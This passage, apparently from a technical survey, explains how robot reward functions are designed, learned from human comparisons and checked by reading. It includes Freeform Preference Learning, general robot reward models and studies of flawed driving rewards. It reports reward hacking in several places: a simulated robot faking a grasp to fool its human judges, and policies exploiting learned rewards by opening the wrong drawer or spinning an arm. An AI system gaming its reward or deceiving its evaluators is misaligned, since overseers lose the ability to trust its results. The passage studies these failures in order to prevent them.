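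Environment edits suit this case better because they don't depend on what most people want. The user moves the bowl until the robot's path is acceptable. But FERRET distinguishes objects by their type and attributes, so if there were a second bowl, it would protect both unless someone gave the heirloom its own attribute.

### A movement that is hard to describe

Suppose the user dislikes the way the arm rises beside their face before it moves forward, but can only say that it feels creepy. FLEX would have to guess which measurement "creepy" refers to. If it chose the distance to the person, the arm might move further away and still rise the same way. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying can ask only about features already on the list, so it might ask about distance too. The user cannot express the objection through environment edits, because those keep the robot's motion fixed and the motion is what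 the user dislikes.

A feature trace might work, because the user could move the arm from the position that bothers them to one that doesn't, without having to name the difference. But Bobu and colleagues' method gives a value to each position separately, so it could learn that the arm should not be beside the user's face, but not that the arm may be there if it arrives slowly.

If the user objects to the movement as a whole, they could still compare videos, as in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment. A neural network might learn the preference from those comparisons, but a person reading the reward would find no term for it.

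## Judging behaviour on several criteria instead of one

People comparing videos of a robot are usually asked which attempt is better overall. If they find a movement creepy, their answer mixes the creepiness with speed, tidiness and everything else. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the criteria they are judging and answer separately for each one. A user could type "creepy" as a criterion, and the robot's reward would then include a score with that name.

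### Why one overall answer is ambiguous

One task in the study is to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Which attempt is better depends on what the person judging them cares about most, and the same person might answer differently on another day.

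If the answers split evenly between the two attempts, the reward model learns that the attempts are equally good. Yet everyone may agree that the spatula is cleaner and that the toast should not fall. If the researchers ask about hygiene and plating separately, the answers to each question become consistent, and the reward model can learn from both. The problem grows with the length of the task because a long attempt has more stages that can go well or badly.

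### How Freeform Preference Learning works

Annotators watch videos of two attempts side by side. For each criterion, they pick the better attempt or mark the two as equal, and the software discards the ties. A reward model, built as a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, then learns to predict the answers. Its input is a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" followed by images from two cameras. At each sampled moment of the attempt, it outputs a number based on everything up to that moment, and the sum of these numbers is the attempt's score. Because the question names the criterion, one network can handle every criterion and can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same.

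For one pair of attempts, training tries to minimise this loss:

loss = −Σₖ log σ(r(preferred attempt, lₖ) − r(other attempt, lₖ))

Here lₖ is the name of criterion k, r is the network's score for an attempt on that criterion, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied once for each criterion. Suppose the network currently gives the two toast attempts these scores:

| Criterion | Score, fingers | Score, spatula | Person prefers | Predicted probability of that answer | Loss |
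|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene | −1 | 1 | spatula | 88% | 0.13 |
| Quality of plating | 1 | 0 | fingers | 73% | 0.31 |
| Speed | 0 | 1 | fingers | 27% | 1.31 |

Most of the total loss of 1.75 comes from speed, where the network predicted the opposite answer, so training will mainly change how the network scores speed. The answers about hygiene and plating favour different attempts, but they don't conflict, because each affects a different score.

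To train a policy, Torne and colleagues write the scores separately into the robot's instruction instead of adding them together with weights, as in the coffee reward. In one example, the instruction to plate the toast is followed by scores of 0.5 for speed, −0.8 for smoothness and −2.1 for hygiene. The software rescales the scores so that 0 is the average of all recorded attempts and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A pretrained vision-language-action model then learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, given that attempt's scores. To make the robot work cleanly and carefully, the operator asks for high scores on those criteria. The "positive" label in π\*0.6 works in a similar way, but this policy receives a number for each criterion instead of a single label.

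The robot then makes new attempts, people compare them, and both networks train again. In a task where the robot folded shorts, early answers were mostly about whether it had made each fold. Once the robot could fold reliably, more answers were about wrinkles and the final alignment.

### Results on physical robots

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a Franka arm, using 20 trials per method on each task. One comparison method imitated the demonstrations. A second also imitated the robot's own successful attempts. Two others learned from overall comparisons, either with the same number of video pairs as the new method or with roughly the same number of answers:

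| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Put a cube in the requested bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also imitate successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, same number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

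The average gain over the next best method was 38 percentage points. That method uses neither comparisons nor scores in the instruction, so the gain reflects several differences between the methods.

The fourth row isolates the effect of keeping criteria separate. It uses the same kind of comparisons, about as many answers and the same policy training, but only one score. The gap is 41 points. The number of answers is less closely matched for the shorts, because collecting as many overall answers would have cost too much. The researchers collected 1,336 overall answers, against roughly 2,400 on separate criteria, though the overall answers took more of the annotators' time.

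The bowl task also favours the new method by design, because only a policy with a separate score for each of the three bowls can be asked for a particular one. The other methods scored fairly close to the one in three expected by chance. Without this task, the new method averages 73% and the next best 40%, so the gain shrinks only to 33 points. With 20 trials, results for a single task are less certain, and the standard error for the shorts is about 10 points for each method.

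### Smaller gains in simulation

The simulated tasks included more comparison methods. One was a version of π\*0.6's method, which learns from success, failure and time. Another used the new reward model but averaged its scores into a single number, which decided how strongly the policy should imitate each attempt. In the first task, the robot puts bread and a can into the right boxes in the right order. In the second, it places a nut on the right-hand peg, and then the researchers ask the same policy for the left-hand peg. The peg scores combine success with speed:

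| Method | Bread and can, success | Right peg | Left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Also imitate successful attempts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Averaged scores | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| π\*0.6's method | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall comparisons, same pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of answers | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

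On the bread and can, separating the criteria gains only 5 points over asking for overall comparisons with the same number of answers. The standard errors are 6 and 9 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Here people's comparisons mattered far more than separating the criteria.

The gain on the pegs comes mostly from speed. With the same number of answers, the new method had a 100% success rate on the right peg and took 253 steps, while overall comparisons gave 95% and took 392 steps. The demonstrations contained fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy had separate scores for speed and for the choice of peg, and it combined the two to make fast placements on the right.

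Averaging the scores did badly, which suggests that separate criteria help the policy as well as the reward model. But that method also trained the policy differently, which could explain the poor result instead. The simulated reward models took no text as input. Each had a fixed output for every criterion, so these experiments test separate criteria but not whether people can name their own.

### What people chose to judge

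The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for three of the four physical tasks, but annotators wrote their own for the toast task. They compared 295 pairs and gave more than 1,400 answers under 41 labels. Many labels were synonyms, and the researchers sorted them into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up more than 280 times, or on nearly every pair. The policy's instruction used five criteria: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating. This gives a reader a short list to check, although someone first had to decide which labels meant the same thing.

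Annotators gave each answer on a separate criterion 1.85 times faster than an overall answer, because they watch the videos once and answer several questions. Five such answers about a pair of videos would still take about 2.7 times as long as one overall answer. Asking for them saves time per useful answer if the extra answers are useful, and the fourth row of the physical results suggests they are.

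### A readable name on an unreadable calculation

Anyone can read the word "hygiene", but nobody can follow how a network with four billion parameters arrives at a hygiene score of −2.1. The label is readable and the calculation is not. The penalty in the coffee reward is readable in both respects. Eureka's spin penalty had a misleading name, but a reader with a calculator could discover that from the formula. No such check exists for the hygiene score. (Reward decomposition also puts names on a network's estimates, but there each reward term can still have a formula of its own.)

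Suppose every clean attempt in the training data used the spatula. The network could learn to give a high hygiene score whenever the spatula is in the gripper, even if the spatula has just been on the floor. This would be causal confusion, and the label "hygiene" could falsely reassure people that the score measures cleanliness.

A user who worries about noise can check the list of criteria and see that people weren't asked to judge it. The user can also watch a few attempts and compare the score for each criterion with their own judgement. This is more informative than checking an overall score, which might be low because of the robot's speed when the user's complaint is about hygiene.

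The timing of the scores can also help. Torne and colleagues plotted the scores for one attempt at setting the table. The scores for the plates, cup and cutlery changed around the times the robot placed those items. The score from a reward model trained on overall comparisons had a large spike near the end, when the robot was not completing any major step. This is a single illustrative attempt, but it shows a fault that a person could find without examining the network's internals.

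Steering the robot also tests whether a label is accurate. If someone asks for a higher speed score and the robot becomes faster without getting careless, the label is probably accurate in similar situations.

Readers also cannot look up what a given score means. A hygiene score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average recorded attempt, and that average changes as the robot improves and new attempts are added to the data. The same score may therefore require better hygiene in a later round. A criterion's name can also make it unclear whether a high score is good or bad. For "destroying the toast", a high score should mean that the toast survived, because annotators chose the attempt they preferred on that criterion.

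The trade-offs are hidden as well. The coffee reward has an explicit trade-off, in which keeping away from the laptop is worth six seconds. Here an operator can ask for high speed and high hygiene, but when the robot can't achieve both, the policy network determines which one falls short. The operator has more control than a fixed reward would allow, but no formula that shows how much speed is traded for hygiene.

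Each criterion can have its own formula if software can measure the preference. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow personal preferences, has an automatic measure for each preference, such as turning a mug so that its handle faces outward. It leaves out open-ended preferences that can't be measured this way. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava et al., 2026) turns free-text preferences into reward code that a reader can inspect, but a preference such as "creepy" has no obvious formula.

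### General-purpose reward models

For Freeform Preference Learning, people compared between 239 and 325 pairs of videos for each physical task. Other researchers aim to avoid collecting any new human feedback. They use a general-purpose reward model that takes a video of a robot and the instruction as input and scores the attempt, even for tasks that may not have been in its training data. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods of this broad kind in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They found that the outputs measure different things, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is or which of two attempts is better. Three models from 2026 show how much the meaning of a "reward" can vary.

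In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to give a score from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. Under their written rubric, a 1 means no relevant change, a 4 means that one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers made failures out of them by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf.

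*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people. For every frame, the model estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability of success. It can also compare two attempts and identify the better one. In expert demonstrations, the correct progress value is the share of the video that has passed. If an expert spends half the video reaching for the toast, a progress of 0.5 means that the gripper has arrived, not that half the work is done. To teach the model about setbacks, the researchers played parts of videos backwards and lowered the progress values to match. They also used comparisons between successful and failed attempts.

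*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing vision-language model instead of training a reward model. It gives the model the video so far and a statement that the video completes the task. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". If that probability rises from 1% to 50% during an attempt, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. This avoids prompting the model to write a percentage, which many open models do poorly.

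### How accurate the general models are

On 2,831 attempts with human-checked scores, the larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 0.665 points on the five-point scale. Its error was the lowest of 22 models at the time, but reached 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot. A later model in *FLORA* (2026) has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.554 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some individual scores are also plainly wrong. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion in a pot but left it on the table and moved an egg instead. RoboReward gave this attempt 5 out of 5, but the correct score was 1.

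Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether models rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They scored each model by the share of pairs it ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly. Robometer scored 0.64 and the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means that Robometer ordered 82% of the pairs correctly.

TOPReward did better than Robometer on another common test, which checks whether scores rise over the course of successful videos. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with frame order, against 0.86 for Robometer. But a score that simply rose with time would get a perfect result, and Chen and colleagues warn that the test doesn't show whether a model follows the instruction. They therefore also scored videos against the wrong instructions, and the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04. So TOPReward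 does respond to the instruction, though it is also sensitive to the prompt's format and the choice of answer word.

Robots can learn from these scores. With RoboReward, a physical arm's success rate at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50%, while a person's success-or-failure labels raised it to 75%. Its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward and to 90% with the person's labels. In a separate experiment by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, Robometer raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

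Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to choose between whole attempts. Scores during an attempt were less reliable, because they tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. None of the evaluators gave a warning when the relevant part of the scene was not visible to the camera.

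### What a single progress score hides

Each model gives its reader something different:

| Model | Output | What a reader can follow |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 1 to 5 at the end | what each score is supposed to mean |
| Robometer | progress and success at every frame | when the score rises or falls |
| TOPReward | log-probability of "True" | the exact statement the model judged |
| Freeform Preference Learning | one score per criterion | which qualities people judged, and how the attempt scored on each |

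None of them shows how the network reached its score. *DenseReward* (2026) adds a one-word reason when the reward drops, such as "collision" or "fall". A person can use the word to decide what to look for in the video, but it is another output of the network and may not name what lowered the reward.

A single score also leaves out whatever the instruction does not mention. If the instruction is to put the toast on the plate, RoboReward's rubric gives full marks when the toast ends up there, even if the robot carried it in its fingers, because only the final state counts. Robometer's developers note that their model can't sense contact forces and has no output for safety.

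Even the task itself can get lost in one number. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The policy started with a success rate of 17.2%, and in 14.1% of attempts it failed by opening the upper drawer further instead. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
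|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a physical arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training. Their success rate also rose, so measuring success alone would have missed the increase in this error.

Robometer's accuracy also looked fine, because a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, however, this fell to 54%, which is close to chance. Most failures involved very little movement and scored low, which raised the average. Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer as progress, so training moved the policy away from low-scoring attempts and towards opening both right and wrong drawers. The researchers removed most of the effect by rescoring each attempt on altered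 images, in which the objects that the instruction didn't name were back in their original places.

A separate criterion called "opened the requested drawer" could have exposed this fault. Its score could still be wrong, because the network computing it would have to distinguish between the drawers, but a person could tell from the name which videos to test it on.

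## Which reward errors reading catches and which it misses

Some of the clearest evidence that reading can expose a faulty reward comes from research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of their reward functions in detail. It identifies serious faults using only the formulas and some arithmetic, without training any policies.

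### Checking what a driving reward pays for

Their first check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second outcome.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 is a weighted sum of five terms. The table applies it to a 1 km route at 60 km/h, with a crash that wrecks the car and leaves it in the opposite lane:

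| Term | Weight | Points for the crash | Points for staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres of progress | 1 | +500 | 0 |
| Gain in speed, in km/h | 0.05 | +3 | 0 |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Share of the car on the pavement | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the car in the opposite lane | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | +501 | 0 |

The damage term has a sensible name and the correct sign, but its weight is far too small. It would have to be 25 million times larger before the parked car came out ahead. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

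The two rewards that passed faced a harder check, which asks how likely a crash must be before driving is no better than staying put. One of them was for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a crash and gains 1 for getting across. If a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and an attempt ends after 20, the returns are:

- crossing safely: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
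- waiting until time runs out: −1
- crashing halfway across: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

If p is the probability of crossing safely, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. It takes this calculation to see the problem, because a crash penalty ten times the size of the prize looks cautious. Part of the problem is the time penalty, which lowers the reward for waiting. Without it, the break-even point would be one crash in 11 crossings. To make driving worthwhile only if the car crashes on no more than one crossing in 100,000, the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000.

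Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still count as acceptable.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a huge penalty can teach an unskilled learner never to move. To avoid this, they suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. They did not test either suggestion.

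The arithmetic is easy, but it requires facts that the formula does not contain. Waiting at the intersection incurs a 1-point penalty only because an attempt lasts 20 seconds and a step lasts 0.2 seconds. Just one of the ten publications fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a step and what ends an attempt. Knox and colleagues had to write to the other research teams for the missing details, so a reader with only the publications could not have repeated all the checks.

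Eight teams also explained how they arrived at their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted it by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that driving researchers pay too little attention to reward design.

### Experts who misjudged four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing a very simple reward. The 30 participants had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed.

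The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking cures that. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

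| State of the agent | True reward | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

This expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and set the rewards for the other two states between those extremes. The order looks sensible, but the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

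A rough calculation shows why the agent does better by never eating. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without becoming thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points), eats for ten steps (10 points) and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9 points). It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water, it is hungry but not thirsty about 90% of the time, so it earns about 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

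Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if the best policy for it did as well on the real goal as the best policy for the true reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' rewards were valid. With them in opposite corners, only 47% were, so more than half of the experts had written a reward that failed in some layouts.

The main cause was that people judged each state separately. Of the participants, 83% described ranking the states by how good they were, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of those who mentioned this said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water, but submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state.

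All four numbers were visible, and anyone could say what they measured. The experts went wrong on the third readability check, which is to work out how the numbers rank whole trajectories. A readable reward makes that calculation possible, but people may still not do it.

The participants also kept changing rewards that worked. Although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward, 97% of participants added extra guidance. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had already tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 over all of training with one of these algorithms and switched to one that scored 1,031.

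Reading would not have prevented this second kind of mistake. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 settings of the four numbers, with three discount factors. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.07). How well a reward trains a robot also depends on the algorithm, and the reward formula contains no information about the algorithm.

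The study covers one toy task, and its participants were trying to train a high-scoring agent, not to audit a reward. A second person with time to calculate a few returns might have caught many of the invalid rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used the same grid world to test whether people choose rewards better when they see a score for how well each reward agrees with someone's preferences. Eleven practitioners chose between rewards on another person's behalf, with and without the score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used the score with people tuning rewards for landing a simulated spacecraft. Ten of its 11 participants still chose rewards that gave frequent guidance over ones that depended only on the result.

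### Rewards that fit the comparisons for the wrong reason

A reward learned from comparisons can contain errors that nobody wrote down. The RoboCar tree, which rewarded a car for facing away from its goal, was one case of causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem systematically in three simulated tasks. A program that knew the true reward made 52,326 comparisons for each task, a neural network learned a reward from them, and a new policy trained on that reward:

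| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch a person's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor training does not explain the failures. In the arm task, the learned reward gave 45.0 points to the policy that usually missed the target and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward.

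**Irrelevant features.** The true reward for the arm depended only on its distance from the target and the effort it used. But the network also received the joints' angles and speeds, and in the training data high speeds were slightly correlated with high rewards. The network learned to reward speed a little, and the trained arm folded up and spun. The more irrelevant measurements Tien and colleagues removed, the better the arm performed.

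Removing irrelevant features did not help with feeding, because there the network misused a relevant one. In almost every training example the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the network could predict the comparisons from a signed distance, which becomes negative behind the mouth:

| Position of the spoon | Distance to the mouth | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | 10 | 10 |
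| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | 10 | −10 |

A robot that makes the first number small feeds the person, but one that minimizes the second moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, as the trained robot did.

**Noisy answers.** Tien and colleagues also made the simulated judge less reliable, for instance by reversing 10% of its answers or by having it skip pairs in which both attempts were poor. The learned rewards still predicted unseen comparisons well, but the policies became much worse. With two of the four kinds of noise, the predictions were at least as accurate as with a perfect judge. A designer who checked only that accuracy would have noticed nothing. (Bewley and colleagues' reward trees coped better with wrong answers, so the damage depends on the task and the method.)

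**Hidden state.** In another version of the feeding task, neither the robot nor the reward model had information about the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited information succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not evaluate the task without information about the food.

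The network received every measurement it needed to recognise a scratch, but it never learned to combine them, even with more data. Adding a single feature called "scratched" improved performance dramatically. A feature with a clear meaning can therefore make a reward more effective as well as easier to read.

### Why training finds the errors

A reward that predicts 97% of comparisons can still produce a useless robot, because training changes which situations the reward has to judge. Suppose the reward for the arm is

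−distance + 0.01 × speed

and the speeds in the training data range from 0 to 10. The second term then adds at most 0.1 and rarely decides a comparison. A test on further examples from the same data will make the reward look excellent.

Training favours whatever behaviour has the highest predicted reward, including behaviour outside those examples. If the arm can spin at a speed of 1,000, the second term is worth 10 points, which may be more than the arm could ever gain by reaching the target. Nobody compared attempts at such speeds, so nothing in the data corrected the error. Training can therefore lead the policy to spin the arm fast, which has a high predicted reward but a low true reward.

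Tien and colleagues measured this shift and found that irrelevant features and noisy answers made it larger. They also tried penalizing the agent for leaving the range of the training data, but it found ways around the penalty and performed even worse. New comparisons of the robot's current behavior are a more promising remedy, and they rescued Bewley and Lecue's agents in FoodLava and LunarLander.

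A reader could have caught some of these faults in a readable reward, for example by seeing "+0.01 × speed" in the formula and asking why the arm should earn points for moving fast. Tien and colleagues' networks had no such formula, so the researchers had to diagnose them with maps of how the reward responded to a small change in each measurement. The missing food would be harder to spot even in a readable reward, because "keep the spoon close to the mouth" sounds like a good rule for feeding someone.

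### Letting the person's reason guide the reward

Causal confusion arises partly because a comparison carries little information. If a person always picks the attempt with the large red box over the one with the small blue box, size and colour explain the answers equally well. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also ask the person for a reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to decide which part of the robot's description of a trajectory should explain the answer.

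A neural network first turns the trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the instruction into a second list, θ, and the reason into a third, ψ. The reward is φ·θ, the weighted sum from the coffee example, except that neither the features nor the weights have names. ReCouPLe then splits φ into two parts. The part that points in the direction of the reason is

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

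where ‖ψ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in ψ. The second part is whatever remains, φ − φ_reason. Each part contributes its own share of the reward, and training pushes the first share to predict the person's answer and the second to be equal for both trajectories. A further rule stops the first share from taking over the whole reward.

Here is how the shares might change for a person who chose the larger cube, which was red:

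| Share of the reward | Larger red cube | Smaller blue cube | Probability of the person's answer from this share alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, before training | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Remainder, before training | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Reason, after training | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Remainder, after training | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Before training, most of the explanation comes from the remainder, which could include the effect of colour, but after training all of it comes from the part linked to the reason.

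The network could still cheat by treating "larger" as another word for "red". The experiments make this harder by using the same reason in several tasks. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it, so colour could not explain both sets of answers. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward ranked a pair of trajectories correctly:

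| Task after the colour swap | Comparisons only, one task | Comparisons only, two tasks | ReCouPLe, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Place the larger cube | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| Pick up, from camera images | 17% | 17% | 71% |
| Push, from camera images | 61% | 67% | 99% |

Without images, accuracy at picking up the cube rose by a factor of 1.5. With images, the gain was larger, because a reward that is right only 17% of the time selects by colour. Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78% on the first task. With four tasks and no images, however, the method scored 86% at pulling the cube, compared with 91% for comparisons alone.

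These experiments were all run in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons, which were always relevant. People may give vague or wrong reasons. The finished reward is also still a neural network. A reason such as "the cube is larger" shapes what the network learns, but someone who inspects the network later won't be able to read that reason in it.

### When the judges are fooled

In causal confusion, the reward model learns the wrong thing from a judge's mostly correct answers. The judge's answers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a public introduction to Christiano and colleagues' research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp.

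The fake grasp was reward hacking, and people's feedback rewarded it because it looked like a real grasp on camera. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded the fake too, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have made it more confident. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

Asking judges for a reason would not have helped either, because a judge who preferred the fake grasp would have sincerely written that the robot was holding the object.

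### Errors a reader can see and errors a reader can miss

Some of these errors are visible in the formula. Others leave a formula that looks right, and a reader has to go beyond it to find them:

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off | a crash penalty of 10 at an intersection | calculate the returns of a few trajectories |
| Stray term | points for the speed of the arm | ask what each term is for |
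| Absent feature | the position of the cart in CartPole | compare the reward with a list of what matters |
| Measure that fails under optimisation | points for walking that a robot can earn by hopping backwards | look for other ways to earn the points |
| Faulty sensor behind a well-named feature | a "grasp" that exists only from one camera angle | test the sensor |

A reader can see both bad trade-offs and stray terms in a reward function, but Booth and colleagues' study of experts shows that people can look at the numbers and still miss a bad trade-off. Stray terms are easier to notice, at least in a short reward function with named features.

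As with the CartPole tree, a reader can spot a missing feature only if they already know it matters. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), the journal version of their driving study, Knox and colleagues listed what a driving reward should cover, including fuel, the law and the passengers' experience, and found that each of the ten rewards lacked at least one item. The list made these gaps easy to see, but a reader can't use it to find a feature that its writers forgot. Users of a coffee robot might list the laptop and the person but never think of the cable that the arm could catch on. A feature that people neglect when they demonstrate a task is likely to be missing from their list too.

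According to Goodhart's law, a measure can describe good behaviour accurately until a robot trains to maximise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from a simulated humanoid benchmark with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two human raters found that all nine moved unnaturally. To check that the training was not to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the trained ones. Knox and colleagues therefore dislike the term "reward hacking", which seems to blame the robot for correctly maximising a faulty reward.

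Hand-written policies like these also give someone reading a reward an easy way to test it. The reader looks for the silliest behavior that would earn a term, rather than asking whether the term sounds right. Knox and colleagues do something similar with a natural measure of progress, the share of the route that a car has completed. A car that always stops halfway earns the same average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but Knox and colleagues, as commuters, would much prefer the second.

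A faulty sensor is the hardest of these errors to find by reading, because the term, its weight and its name can all be correct. The same problem affects AI models used as judges. While preparing *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers found, by watching the videos, that a vision-language model had scored footage in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. They then rendered the videos again from better angles. The equivalent test for the coffee robot is to put a laptop on the table, block part of the camera's view with the cup, and compare the robot's "distance to laptop" with a tape measurement.

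## Predicting what a robot will do from its reward

A robot's behavior depends on its body, its surroundings and how its training went, as well as on its reward function. The formula contains none of these other factors, even when its trade-offs are sensible, no features are missing and the sensors work. The last step of the argument for readable rewards, however, is that a person who knows such a reward can anticipate what the robot will do.

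### One reward, four robots

In the coffee task, the robot loses 1 point per second and 6 points for carrying the cup close to the laptop. Suppose four robots each have the best possible policy for this reward:

| Robot | Return, direct path | Return, clear path | Path it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original arm (10 s or 14 s) | −16 | −14 | clear |
| Same arm at half speed (20 s or 28 s) | −26 | −28 | direct |
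| Original arm, with a chair that lengthens the clear path to 18 s | −16 | −18 | direct |
| Arm too short for the clear path | −16 | not possible | direct |

A user who worries about spills might halve the arm's speed. Once the robot has adapted to the new speed, it carries the coffee past the laptop, because it now loses 8 points by taking the detour and still only 6 by passing the laptop. The reward hasn't changed, and someone who had read it carefully and watched the original arm would expect the robot to keep taking the detour.

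### Policies that fall short of the reward

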